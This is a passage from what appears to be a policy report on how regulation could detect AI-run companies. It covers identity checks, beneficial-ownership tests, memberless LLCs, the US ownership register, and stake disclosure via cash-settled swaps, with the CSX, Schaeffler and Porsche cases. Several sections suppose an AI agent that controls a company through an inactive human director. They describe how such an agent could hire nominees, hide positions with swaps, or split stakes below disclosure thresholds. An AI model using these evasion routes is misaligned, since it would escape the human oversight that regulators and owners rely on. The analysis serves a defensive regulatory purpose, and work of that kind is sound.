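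FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a third proposal on November 9. It would have made financial institutions keep records of international transfers above $250, down from $3,000. FinCEN would also have applied the lower threshold to its Travel Rule, which requires institutions to pass information about a transfer to one another. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that both thresholds remain at $3,000. The agencies had received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters warned that the change would burden small institutions and push people who send money to relatives abroad towards less supervised services.

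Regulators never put any of the three proposals into effect, so withdrawing them leaves existing gaps open but adds no new ones. The wallet rule would probably have revealed less about AI-run entities than its opponents feared. An exchange can check its own customer's passport, but it would often have had to rely on that customer to name the holder of the other wallet, and the customer might not know that the holder was a program. The rule would not have covered payments between two self-custodied wallets. The lower transfer threshold might have mattered more, because agents can easily make many small payments, and a $400 transfer abroad would have left a record that investigators could later connect to others.

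In July 2026 FinCEN and four other US agencies proposed customer identification rules for stablecoin issuers, according to NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*. The rules would apply to an issuer's own customers, who may not include people who receive its stablecoins from other wallets.

### What it would cost to cheat

Stricter checks also take up honest people's time and put their personal data at risk. Coin Center, which campaigns for cryptocurrency users, points out that every store of names, photographs and Social Security numbers becomes a target for thieves. Forgers can use stolen records to build new synthetic identities, so a check that collects more data can end up helping them. A good remedy would therefore make false accounts much harder to open while adding very little difficulty for honest customers.

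Requiring customers to appear in person defeats a generated face, because there is no video feed to replace. To open a hundred accounts, an entity then needs a hundred visits by people willing to show their own documents, or forged ones good enough to pass inspection by hand.

With a government digital identity, the state, rather than the bank, checks a person once and issues a signed credential that a bank can verify in seconds. Forging the signature is impractical, so a fraudster has to deceive the issuing office, steal the credential or persuade its owner to share it. The main risk to honest users is that a badly designed system lets the government see everywhere they use their credential.

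Personhood credentials are meant to avoid that kind of tracking. *Personhood credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, describes a system in which an issuer confirms that someone is a real person and gives each person only one credential. In one possible design, the person's phone holds a secret key. When the person joins a website, the phone proves that the key belongs to an enrolled human, without revealing which one, and calculates a pseudonym from the key and the website's name. Joining again produces the same pseudonym, so the site can enforce one account per person. Another site receives a different pseudonym, and the two sites cannot match the pseudonyms to each other.

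This would have been useful against the fake identities in the AISI incident, because each would have needed a separate human. It is less suited to banks, which must know a customer's legal name. The privacy protection also hinders investigators, because if nobody can link a person's pseudonyms, nobody can use them to add up what one entity holds in different places.

Holding nominees liable can raise the price they charge for lending their names. Suppose a nominee would charge a fee f if there were no penalty, but has a probability p of being caught and losing an amount L. A risk-neutral nominee who understands the risk will ask for at least f + pL. For illustration, with a $200 fee, a 2% chance of being caught and a $50,000 penalty, the price of an account rises from $200 to $1,200. A hundred accounts would then cost $120,000 instead of $20,000, but for an entity that needs only one, the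 extra $1,000 is a minor business expense. The penalty also does not deter mules who think they have an ordinary job, and it may fall hardest on them.

| Remedy | Cost to an honest user | Cost to a dishonest one |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance in person | A journey, which may be hard for disabled people or those far from a branch | A willing person or a convincing physical forgery for each account |
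| Government digital identity | Little for those who have it; exclusion for those without papers; possible tracking | Theft or rental of a real credential |
| Personhood credential | One enrolment, and trouble if the key is lost | Rental of one person's credential for each account on a site |
| Liability for nominees | More caution and paperwork for legitimate directors and agents | Higher fees for informed stand-ins |

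Digital identity seems the most cost-effective defence against forged identities, and making nominees liable is a sensible addition against people hired to act as directors. Neither would do much about a director who opened the account herself and then stopped paying attention. To find her, a bank would have to invite her back and ask about the business, for instance why the company bought shares in three of its suppliers. The meeting would take an honest owner an hour, but a director who signs whatever arrives would struggle to answer unless the AI agent had briefed her beforehand.

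## Tracing a company to the person who controls it

Meeting a company's director helps only if the bank knows whom to invite. A company's shareholder may be another company, a trust or a paid stand-in. Before FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), American banks had no general duty to identify the people behind such a shareholder, so criminals could hold accounts through companies without any bank having to learn their names.

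### Ownership, control and the fallback

Under the international standard set by FATF, a bank follows three steps. It first looks for anyone with a controlling share of the company, commonly 25%. If nobody has one, or if the bank doubts that the main shareholder is in charge, it looks for someone who controls the company by other means, such as a right to appoint the board or a loan that lets the lender dictate decisions. If it finds no such person, it records a senior manager.

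The American rule is simpler and weaker. Under FinCEN's *CDD Rule FAQs*, a bank must identify everyone who owns 25% or more of a company, directly or indirectly, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A company therefore has between one and five beneficial owners under the rule, since at most four people can own 25% each. The company can name any senior official as the individual who runs it, such as its treasurer, even if someone with no title gives the orders.

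To find an indirect share, the bank multiplies the percentages along each chain of companies and adds the results. Suppose an investor called Tomas owns 40% of company A, which owns 50% of company B. Tomas's share of B is 40% × 50% = 20%, which is below a 25% threshold. He may still direct both companies. If small investors who rarely vote own the rest of A, his 40% is enough to choose its board, and A's half of B lets him block any decision there that needs a majority. In FinCEN's example, an owner called Betty holds 20% through one company and counts only because she holds another 16⅔% through a second, for a total of 36⅔%.

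British law instead treats a person who has a majority of A's votes, or who otherwise dominates A, as holding everything A holds. If Tomas dominates A, he counts as holding 50% of B. Someone who owns 60% of A, when A owns 40% of B, counts as holding 40% of B and is over the threshold, although multiplying the two stakes gives only 24%, just under the threshold.

A person's share is harder to calculate when companies own each other in a loop. In one example, Tomas owns 10% of company A, and A's wholly owned subsidiary B owns the other 90%. His direct share of A is 10%, going once around the loop adds 9%, going around again adds 8.1%, and so on. The total is 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.90), or 100%. A bank that counts only his direct share records 10% and finds no owner. If Tomas then gives his shares to B, the two companies own each other entirely and his calculated share falls to zero, although he may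 still sign every contract. Britain generally bars a subsidiary from owning shares in its parent, but some other legal systems allow it.

### Taking the human out

The tests work fairly well on Tomas, because a diligent investigator who looked past the percentages would find him. They give odder results when an AI agent makes the decisions.

| Test | Owner-director who has stopped deciding | Paid nominee with all the shares | Company with no members |
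|---|---|---|---|
| 25% ownership | Her, correctly | The nominee, unless someone admits the arrangement | Nobody |
| Control by other means | Her, if she could still dismiss the agent | Whoever instructs the nominee, or nobody if that is a program | Nobody, unless a person can override the program |
| Senior manager | Her | Usually the nominee again | Whoever agrees to take the post |

Most national laws don't count software as a beneficial owner because the definition requires a natural person, according to *Predictions and facts* by Open Ownership, an organisation that helps governments build ownership registers. Open Ownership knew of no company that an AI owned and controlled without human involvement. But it expected AI to change which people a company must report, since control is part of most definitions of a beneficial owner. For example, a manager who passes every decision to an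 AI agent may stop being a controller, and the contractor who sets the agent's goals may become one.

FinCEN expects the person listed in the management role to be responsible for running the company and to have access to information about its daily operations. The inactive director formally meets that description, and the bank's form has no field to show that she no longer makes decisions.

The American rule forbids a company from naming a nominee as its owner, but relies on the company to comply. A bank may accept what the company's representative says about who owns it, without investigating the ownership structure, unless the bank knows of facts that cast reasonable doubt on that information.

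### Companies with no members

The last column of the table comes from the American law professor Shawn Bayern, who argued in 2014 that existing US law could produce such a company. His scheme uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and can mostly write their own internal rules. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a specified program decides. The founder transfers money and equipment to the company and then resigns. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, and the program makes the company's decisions.

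By default, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted in some form. But the company's operating agreement can change this rule, because it is not on the act's list of rules that agreements can't alter. Bayern also describes a fallback in which two LLCs are each other's only member, so Tomas is a member of neither.

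The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputed this reading of the statutes in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). One difficulty is that the uniform act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is unclear what keeps the agreement in force after the last member leaves. Bayern replied in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that courts cannot disregard a statute merely because the result is strange. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's legal argument and found it alarming. LoPucki argued that such entities would suit criminals and would be hard to abolish because states and countries compete for company registrations.

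No leading court decision has settled the question. Wyoming has taken a partial step by recognising organisations that may be "algorithmically managed", while some other states have passed bills against legal personhood for AI, according to Open Ownership. Creating a special registered legal form for AI agents would be a more open way to reach a similar result.

A memberless company would still have trouble opening an account at an American bank. The ownership test can identify no one, but the bank must also have the name of one human who runs the company. The program would have to recruit someone, lie, or use a cryptocurrency wallet instead of a bank. A program willing to recruit someone hardly needs Bayern's memberless company, because the same person could own the shares. Bayern's argument matters more for liability, since a company that causes harm could have no owner to pursue.

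### Who benefits, and who answers for it

Andres Knobel, who leads research on beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, has proposed two fixes. In a May 2025 article, Knobel separates companies in which AI only forges documents or automates paperwork from companies that AI really controls. The first kind adds little to the old problems of nominees and ready-made companies. A human who programs a fixed rule, such as buying gold below a certain price, also remains in control. But a founder with no technical background who pays for an autonomous system may have no real influence over what the company does. One fix is to add benefit to the definition of a beneficial owner, as Colombia does by counting a right to receive dividends. People will presumably go on using AI to enrich themselves, so whoever gets the money should count as an owner.

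This works well against an ordinary nominee, who takes a fixed fee while the profit goes to someone else, perhaps as consultancy payments or a loan that nobody expects to be repaid. An investigator who follows the profit will find that person. Knobel accepts that registers would then need details of assets, bank accounts and payments as well as a passport, which is far more intrusive.

The test works poorly when a company keeps its profit. Suppose an AI-run company earns $1 million, pays its nominee $2,000 and reinvests the other $998,000 in servers. If the law counts only people who receive a substantial part of the profit, nobody qualifies. If it counts anyone who gains financially, the nominee qualifies, but so do the staff, the landlord and the cloud provider's shareholders. A definition based on payouts therefore works worst for the entities that accumulate the most. A definition that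 also covered the right to future profits would work better, but it would usually lead back to the registered shareholder.

Knobel also proposes, in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), that every company should need at least one verified human who is liable for it. Knobel imagines an agent that is told to design the most appealing shoe and sets up a company to sell shoes, because sales would prove the design's appeal. Prison cannot deter the agent, and it could create hundreds of companies, each with limited liability. Knobel would therefore suspend remote company formation until officials can reliably detect fake video, and require the human to appear in person, perhaps at a police station or a bank. Countries could insist on a local resident or on a licensed professional to confirm that the human exists. The check would apply again whenever ownership changed,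 because an agent could otherwise buy a company that a human had registered.

Nominees are the weak point here too, and Knobel acknowledges that an agent could hire one to attend in person. British experience suggests that requiring a human director achieves little by itself. Every British company has needed at least one since 2008, and professional nominees filled the role for many of them. Making nominees liable would raise their price, but limiting how many companies each person could answer for would help more. India, for instance, generally caps directorships at 20 per person, so an entity that wanted a thousand Indian companies would need at least 50 directors, any of whom might expose it.

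The benefit test is worth having as a way to find a hidden human. Requiring an accountable human gives a court someone to summon when there is no hidden human. Neither proposal would reveal that the inactive director's company is AI-run, because she is both its beneficiary and its accountable human, but Knobel's second rule would at least give her a reason to read the documents she signs.

### America's brief register

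A central ownership register lets an investigator search by name or company without already knowing which bank holds the ownership file. Congress ordered one in the Corporate Transparency Act of January 2021. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to it. Reporting began in January 2024 and was meant to cover about 32 million companies. Courts issued nationwide injunctions late that year and early in 2025. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the law against American companies and then exempted them. Only about 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to report.

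FinCEN made the exemption permanent on August 11, 2026. Foreign companies must still report their foreign owners but not their American ones, and FinCEN will delete the information it holds about Americans. In the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent said the rule gave relief to millions of law-abiding owners without compromising national security.

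Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on October 27, arguing that FinCEN has rewritten the act. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) puts the exempted share at 99.9% of businesses, which is consistent with a fall from 32 million companies to 20,000. The states also want the court to stop the deletion, which FinCEN plans to finish by February 2027. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) says it is unclear whether this has begun. The exemptions remain in force during the case.

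The lost register would have given the inactive director's name but no information about her agent. It would still have been useful because it covered everyone with substantial control, while the banking rule requires naming only one manager. An investigator suspicious of one company could also have searched the register for others with the same owner. Investigators must now piece that list together from banks, tax files and state records, and most states do not ask who owns a company.

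Banks must still collect information about the owners of their company customers, but FinCEN proposed changes to that duty on November 17, 2026. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) describes three changes. The proposal would write the February relief on repeat identification into the rule. It would confirm that banks may ask about owners' immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it. It would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number. People who are ineligible for a Social Security number use an individual taxpayer number to pay tax. Comments are due by January 19, 2027.

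None of the three changes alters the 25% threshold or requires information on more than one manager. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), which relays the Treasury's announcement, describes the second change more broadly, as a power to obtain any additional information about owners that may help reduce risk. A bank could use that power to ask whether an owner still makes the decisions, but banks could already set stricter policies than the rule requires.

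Under the February relief, a bank that has already asked who owns a company must ask again only if it learns facts that cast doubt on the earlier answer or if its own risk procedures call for it. A routine review does not count as a reason. WilmerHale sees little value in collecting the same information repeatedly, which seems right for an honest company. An AI-run company would often give the same answer each time too, because its registered owner has not changed, but asking again would give the bank an occasion to speak to her.

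### Britain and the European Union

Britain, by contrast, has required new company directors and people with significant control to prove their identity since November 18, 2025, through either a government service or an authorised firm. Existing ones had about a year to comply. Each verified person receives a code that links their roles, so Companies House can see when one individual is attached to hundreds of companies. These measures should make invented directors much rarer and nominees who serve many companies easier to spot. But they don't test whether a verified person controls the company, which the company still declares for itself.

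The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, improves the tests. It sets the ownership threshold at 25% or more and allows a lower one, generally no higher than 15%, for riskier kinds of company. Companies and banks must check for control by other means in every case, not only when the ownership test finds no one. If Tomas controls A through a right to appoint its board, A's 50% stake in B makes him a beneficial owner of B, whatever figure comes from multiplying the stakes along the chain. A companion directive requires the bodies that run the registers to verify what companies file and lets them inspect business premises.

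The regulation also improves the fallback for a company that cannot identify a beneficial owner. The company must declare this, explain why, and list its senior managers, whom the regulation does not treat as beneficial owners. This is probably the most useful of these reforms for finding AI-run entities, because the record shows that no owner was found instead of naming the chief executive as the owner. A supervisor could search for fast-growing companies with no identified owner. The search would miss the inactive director's company, but it would find a memberless company or a closed loop that filed truthfully.

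### What registers contain, and who uses them

Existing registers have a mixed record. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), a report by the campaign group Global Witness, examined Britain's register two years after it opened. About 335,000 companies had declared that they had no beneficial owner, more than 300 appeared to own themselves through a chain of other companies, and over 4,000 listed owners were under two years old. Many of the companies that declared no owner were probably right, since a firm with five equal partners has nobody above the 25% threshold. An ownerless AI company would have been hard to pick out among them.

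Better identity checks would catch entries that list toddlers as owners, but other gaps come from the law's design. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2023), Arun Advani and colleagues studied a separate British register of overseas companies that own property. The public could not identify the beneficial owners of about 70% of the properties. Most of these gaps resulted from choices in the legislation, such as keeping information about trusts private, rather than from owners breaking the rules. Internationally, FATF reported in 2022 that about half of countries had the necessary laws on beneficial ownership, but only 9% were applying them effectively.

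People do use open registers. A British government review in 2019 found that investigators valued the company register as a starting point but worried about its accuracy. It also found that the median company had spent £125 on complying. The best evidence that registers change behaviour comes from property. In *The End of Londongrad?*, Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi found that purchases by companies from tax havens fell after Britain moved to make overseas owners disclose themselves. That is encouraging for fighting corruption, but the effect depends on buyers fearing exposure. An AI agent that buys through a respectable owner's company has no name of its own to keep off the register, and the owner may not know there is anything to hide.

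## Setting disclosure thresholds that swaps cannot avoid

An investigator using an ownership register starts with a company and looks for the person behind it, whereas the size of a holding triggers stake disclosure whether or not anyone suspects a crime. The register entry for the company with the inactive director would look ordinary. But an announcement that it had bought a tenth of one of its suppliers would give the supplier's managers a strong reason to find out who was making the buyer's decisions.

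An investor's stake in a company is hard to measure because the investor can use contracts with banks to profit from the company's shares without owning them. Between 2006 and 2008, three buyers used such contracts to build positions of 15%, 36% and 74% in large companies, far more than the public knew about.

### What triggers an announcement

Congress passed the Williams Act in 1968, when more bidders were taking over companies by making offers directly to shareholders, who had to decide whether to sell while knowing little about the bidder. The act's disclosure rule is meant to alert the market to every large, rapid accumulation of shares that might shift control of a company, according to *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. An investor whose stake passes 5% files a form called Schedule 13D. The form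 covers the buyer's identity, background, residence and citizenship, the size of the stake, the source of the money and the purpose of the purchase, but it has no field for whether a person or a program chose the shares.

Investors who are not trying to influence control of a company can usually file the shorter Schedule 13G. In September 2026 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) clarified when an investor can talk to a company without losing that option, according to Goodwin's *SEC Staff Clarifies Schedule 13G Implications of Shareholder Engagement* (2026). An investor that buys shares quietly may therefore have to disclose less about itself than one that complains to the board.

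European thresholds are often lower than the American one. European Union law requires disclosure at 5% but lets member states set a lower threshold. Germany and Britain both use 3%. The inactive director's company has 4% of each listed supplier, so it would have to disclose its holding in a German or British supplier but not in an American one.

A lower threshold means more paperwork. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Meldepflichten bei Veränderung von Beteiligungsverhältnissen* (2008), a German government answer to questions from members of parliament, counts 14,408 notices about shareholdings in roughly 18 months. In a sample of about 4,100, 49% concerned the 3% threshold, which suggests that starting at 3% instead of 5% roughly doubles the number of notices. The regulator, BaFin, found 622 breaches over the same period but had fined only 32 of them, by an average of about €4,700, a negligible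 amount for a buyer planning to take over a company.

### How a swap gives exposure without ownership

Suppose an investor wants the return on 1 million shares that trade at $50. A bank agrees to pay the investor any rise in the price, plus any dividends. The investor agrees to pay the bank any fall in the price, plus 5% annual interest on $50 million. If the price is $60 a year later and there have been no dividends, the bank owes $10 million and the investor owes $2.5 million, so the investor gains $7.5 million. Borrowing $50 million at the same rate to buy the shares would have produced the same profit. The contract is called a cash-settled swap because the two sides exchange only money. It gives the investor no right to vote the shares or receive them.

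Without a hedge, the bank would lose $10 million on the swap when the price rose, so it usually buys 1 million shares at the start. The gain on those shares covers the payment to the investor, and the bank keeps the interest. The swap therefore takes 1 million shares off the market, as an ordinary purchase would, but the bank owns them rather than the investor.

The investor can later obtain the shares in two ways. If both sides agree, the bank can deliver them when the swap ends. Otherwise the swap settles in cash, the bank sells the shares it no longer needs, and the investor buys shares in the market at about the same time. The swap fixes the cost of this purchase before anyone else knows it is coming. If the price has reached $80, the investor pays $80 million for the shares but receives $30 million on the swap, so the net cost is still $50 million plus interest.

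The client's influence over votes is less certain. In *CSX Corporation v. The Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP*, a 2008 ruling on one of these stakes, Judge Lewis Kaplan found that some banks never voted their hedge shares, some voted as they saw fit, and some might vote as the client wished, since a helpful bank could expect more business. Even a bank that abstains increases the weight of the other votes. If banks hold 28% of a company as hedges and do not vote, an investor with 4% has 4 of the remaining 72 votes, or 5.6%.

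The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black called this kind of position "hidden (morphable) ownership" in a 2006 article, which Kaplan cites. It is hidden because the investor need not disclose it, and morphable because the investor can turn it into votes when needed. Hu and Black also described the reverse, "empty voting", which means holding votes with little or no financial stake in the company, for example after borrowing shares just before a meeting.

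### Three stakes that the rules missed

TCI, a London hedge fund, decided in 2006 that CSX, one of the largest American railroads, would be worth more under different policies. According to Kaplan, TCI signed its first swaps on October 20, 2006. They covered 1.7% of the company by the end of that month, 8.8% by the end of the year and 13.6% by mid-February 2007, when TCI had not yet bought any shares. It spread the swaps over eight banks so that none would need to hold more than 5% and file its own disclosure. In April 2007, after TCI had started to replace some swaps with shares, its total exposure reached 15.1%.

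The American rule counted only shares that TCI could vote or sell, so TCI's counted stake in CSX was zero until the spring of 2007 and about 4% afterwards. A second fund, 3G, began buying CSX shares in February 2007 and stayed below 5% even with its swaps included. The two funds' shares together passed 5% by April 10, but this required disclosure only if the funds were already working as a group, which they did not declare until December 19.

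The stake became known mainly because TCI told CSX's managers about its swaps to put pressure on them. In March 2007, TCI also notified the antitrust authorities that it planned to buy more than $500 million of CSX shares. CSX mentioned both the notice and the swaps in its quarterly report on April 18, so the public learned of the position eight months before the funds filed a Schedule 13D.

CSX sued in 2008. Kaplan ruled that TCI counted as the owner of the banks' hedge shares because it had used the swaps as part of a scheme to avoid disclosure, but he concluded that precedent barred the court from stopping the funds from voting. The funds won four of the twelve board seats. On appeal, the Second Circuit agreed not to block the votes, since shareholders had known about the stake for roughly six months before the meeting. Its three judges disagreed about whether the swaps made TCI the owner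 of the hedge shares and left that question open. In July 2011, three years after the shareholders' vote, they sent Kaplan's finding that the funds had formed a group back to him because he had not established that the funds had teamed up specifically to acquire shares.

One of the appeal judges, Ralph Winter, argued that swaps alone are of little use in a fight for control. He reasoned that if persuasion fails, the investor has to end the swaps and buy shares at the market price, paying for both. TCI did replace some of its swaps with shares as the vote approached. But Winter's argument understates the advantage of holding swaps, because the gain on a swap offsets the rise in the share price, and when the swap ends, the bank sells shares that the investor can buy. TCI also moved swaps worth about 9% of CSX to Deutsche Bank and Citigroup in late 2007, and its founder, Christopher Hohn, acknowledged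 discussing whether those two banks might be helpful in a vote.

Schaeffler, a family-owned German maker of bearings, went much further in its pursuit of Continental, a larger supplier of car parts. When it announced a takeover bid in July 2008, Schaeffler revealed that it had 2.97% of the shares, a right to acquire another 4.95% and swaps on about 28%. The German disclosure thresholds were 3% for shares and 5% for rights to acquire them. Investors did not have to add the two together, and cash-settled swaps did not count at all, so Schaeffler built a position of nearly 36% without having to disclose it. Schaeffler pointed out that if it ended the swaps, up to 28% of Continental's shares could be offered to it under its own bid.

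The public found out only because Schaeffler decided to bid. It had signed the swap with Merrill Lynch about four months earlier, on March 17 (MLex, *Company Statement*, 2008). BaFin concluded in August that the strategy had not broken any disclosure rule (Zetzsche, *Hidden Ownership in Europe*, 2009). Continental's managers still negotiated an increase from €69.37 to €75 a share and a promise that Schaeffler would stay below 50% until August 2012, but by then Schaeffler already had access to more than a third of the company.

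Germany had just passed a reform that would make investors count shares and rights to acquire them together. According to a calculation in the Deutscher Bundestag document, the reform would have made Schaeffler's position public by July 11, four days before the company announced its decision to bid. The reform still would not have covered the swaps, because the government had judged that information about them was not worth the cost of reporting.

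Porsche's purchase of Volkswagen shares showed how badly a hidden position can hurt other investors. In September 2008, Porsche announced a 35.14% stake. On October 26, it disclosed that it held 42.6% in shares and cash-settled options on another 31.5%, a total of 74.1% (Porsche SE, *Porsche heads for domination agreement*, 2008). The options paid Porsche the amount by which Volkswagen's share price exceeded an agreed level. German law did not require Porsche to disclose them. It also did not require Porsche to disclose its latest share purchases, because there was no disclosure threshold between 30% and 50%.

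The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20% of Volkswagen, so less than 6% of the shares remained for everyone else. Many investors had sold Volkswagen short, meaning they had borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. Porsche said it had found far more short positions than expected and wanted to let their holders close them without rushing. The short sellers rushed to buy shares anyway, and the price at one point exceeded €1,000, according to Porsche SE's *Short Sellers Responsible for Extreme Price Movements in Volkswagen Ordinary Shares* (2008).

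Disclosure thresholds did not reveal any of these positions while the buyers still wanted to hide them. An AI-run entity that never wanted to win a board vote or make a bid would have no reason to reveal its position.

### Europe closed the gap and the United States did not

Britain acted early because contracts for difference, which work much like cash-settled swaps, were common there. Since June 2009, investors in British companies have had to count these contracts along with their shares toward the 3% disclosure threshold. Germany began requiring disclosure of cash-settled positions in 2012.

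In 2013 the European Union amended its Transparency Directive to cover any instrument whose economic effect is similar to that of a right to acquire shares, whether it settles in shares or cash. Investors must add these instruments to the shares they own. A cash-settled option counts according to its "delta", the amount its value changes when the share price changes by one unit. An ordinary swap has a delta of 1, so a swap on 1 million shares counts as 1 million shares. Investors may not subtract bets against the same company to get below the threshold.

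These rules would have revealed all three positions much earlier. Schaeffler would have had to report within days of its combined position passing 5% rather than 3%, because Germany's 3% threshold applies only to shares. TCI passed 5% in swaps between mid-November and the end of December 2006, so under the same threshold the public would have learned of its position about a year before the Schedule 13D.

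The SEC has sped up disclosure without changing which holdings count toward the threshold. In October 2023 it shortened the deadline for an initial Schedule 13D from ten calendar days to five business days and required filers to submit the form as machine-readable data, according to Ballard Spahr (2023). It had also proposed to treat holders of some cash-settled derivatives as owners of the underlying shares, though it left swaps to a separate proposal. It did not adopt this change and instead issued guidance on the existing rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Adopts Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rules*. Anyone who files a Schedule 13D must now list every derivative linked to the company's shares, including cash-settled ones, but holding a standard swap does not by itself require anyone to file.

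The separate proposal was rule 10B-1, which the SEC published in December 2021, months after the collapse of Archegos, an investment firm with very large hidden swap positions. According to AIMA, a hedge fund trade association, the rule would have required holders of large swap positions to report them, along with any related shares, and would have made the information public. The SEC never adopted it. *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule* (Marcus, Tropp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SEC withdrew 14 proposals on June 12, 2025, and Free Writings & Perspectives (2025) lists 10B-1 among them.

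Guidance from 2026 has made the American position clearer and more reassuring for investors who use swaps. In January the SEC's staff told Bank of America that a bank and its client do not become a group merely by signing derivative contracts in the ordinary course of business, according to O'Melveny's *SEC Interpretive Letter to Bank of America Clarifies Section 13 "Group" Status* (2026). On July 9 the staff confirmed, in answers reprinted in Olshan's *SEC Issues New Interpretation Q&As Relating to Formation of Investment Vehicles* (2026), that a standard cash-settled swap does not by itself make the investor an owner of the shares, including any the bank buys as a hedge. An investor may still count as an owner if it uses a swap to tell the bank how to vote or to arrange to buy the bank's hedge shares later. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Issues New Section 13(g) and (d) and Schedule 14A Interpretations*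 (2026) describes this as largely a restatement of positions the SEC has held since the CSX case.

The July guidance relies heavily on intent. To show that a swap was part of a scheme to evade disclosure, the SEC would look at whether the investor knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the swap would create a false impression of a purely economic interest. Kaplan could infer TCI's purpose from emails, meetings and testimony. But the inactive director may not know that her company has any swaps, and her AI agent may have chosen them because they required less cash. An investigator would have to work from the agent's logs, and a court would have to decide whether the reasons recorded there count as the company's knowledge.

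### The case for letting investors buy quietly

Tighter disclosure has serious opponents. In 2011 the law firm Wachtell, Lipton petitioned the SEC to cut the ten-day deadline to one day. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Robert Jackson argued against it in *The Law and Economics of Blockholder Disclosure* (2012). They pointed out that large outside shareholders can make managers more accountable, which benefits every shareholder. But an outsider pays for a campaign alone, and may not bother if an early announcement pushes up the share price before they have bought enough. Bartlit Beck, a law firm, likewise argues that activist investors need to invest secretly, in amounts large enough to cover the cost of their efforts.

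For example, suppose an activist expects to raise the value of a $10 billion company by $400 million, and the campaign will cost $25 million. With 5% of the shares, the activist gains $20 million, which doesn't cover the cost. With 8%, the gain is $32 million and the campaign is worthwhile. The break-even stake is 25 ÷ 400, or 6.25%. If a shorter deadline or a lower threshold stops the activist at 5%, the campaign does not happen, and the other shareholders miss out on more than $360 million.

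Supporters of earlier disclosure worry more about the people who sell during the quiet period. In the example, whoever sells the activist the extra 3% unknowingly gives up $12 million. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, said in 2023 that in fast-paced markets the public should not have to wait ten days to learn that someone is trying to influence control of a company, according to Compliance Week's *SEC adopts shorter reporting deadlines for beneficial ownership*. Hester Peirce, a commissioner who opposed the shorter deadlines, replied that "disparities in information are central to the functioning of our markets", as the National Law Review reports.

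Bebchuk and Jackson have the stronger argument when the buyer makes the company more valuable, because the remaining shareholders gain much more than those who sold lose. Their argument is weaker when the buyer profits at the other shareholders' expense. For example, if the inactive director's company gained influence over its supplier, it could use that influence to get lower prices. The regulator cannot tell in advance which kind of buyer it is dealing with, and knowing whether the buyer is a person or a program would not help.

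Confidential reports could avoid much of this conflict. An early public announcement harms activists because other investors read it and bid up the price. If investors reported to the regulator alone at 2% or 3%, and to the public at 5%, the activist in the example would be no worse off than under the present threshold, and the regulator could start looking into an unfamiliar buyer. But the supplier's managers, who have the strongest motive to investigate, would not learn of the stake until it reached 5%.

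### Title, exposure or control

Suppose the inactive director's company increases its position in one listed supplier, which has 100 million shares. It keeps its 4 million shares and adds swaps on another 6 million. It buys cash-settled options on 5 million shares with a delta of 0.4, which give the same exposure as 2 million shares. It also lends money to the supplier's founder, who pledges 9 million shares as security. The position has three quite different sizes, depending on what the law counts.

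| Holding | Legal title | Economic exposure | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million shares | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Swaps on 6 million shares | 0% | 6% | up to 6% |
| Cash-settled options on 5 million shares, delta 0.4 | 0% | 2% | up to 5% |
| Loan secured on 9 million shares | 0% | 0% | up to 9% |
| **Total** | **4%** | **12%** | **up to 24%** |

Title is the easiest to check because the share register shows it, but it misses most of this position. The American test is somewhat broader because it also counts shares that an investor can vote, sell or soon acquire. But if the swaps and options are standard and the founder keeps up the repayments, the company has only 4% under that test and does not have to file.

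Possible control is closest to what a supervisor cares about, but it is hard to calculate. Reaching 24% would require the share price to rise enough for the banks to hedge the options in full, the banks to hand over their shares or votes, and the founder to default. These things may never happen together. A rule based on possible control would require investors to predict what banks and borrowers will do, and honest investors would reach different answers.

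Anyone can calculate economic exposure from the contracts, without deciding what the company or its AI agent intended. The company would report its 12% in Britain or the European Union. But a rule based on exposure would not cover the loan, and one that counted only net exposure would also miss empty voting. The company could sign an opposite swap on 4 million shares with another bank, which would cut its net exposure to 8% but leave its votes unchanged. The European ban on subtracting such bets deals with this problem.

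The best trigger is therefore probably the European one, which adds shares to gross exposure, with a separate duty to report any agreement that could deliver votes, including a pledge. The United States could adopt it without settling the dispute about early disclosure, since the SEC could count swaps and keep the threshold at 5%.

A careful buyer can also stay just below any published threshold, as Schaeffler did with its 2.97%. An entity that wanted 30% of the supplier could divide the position among seven companies holding up to 4.9% each. With a 3% threshold, it would need eleven companies holding up to 2.9% each. A human buyer would have to recruit more directors and keep track of more paperwork for the four extra companies, but an AI agent could do most of that work cheaply.

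## Adding up holdings spread over many entities

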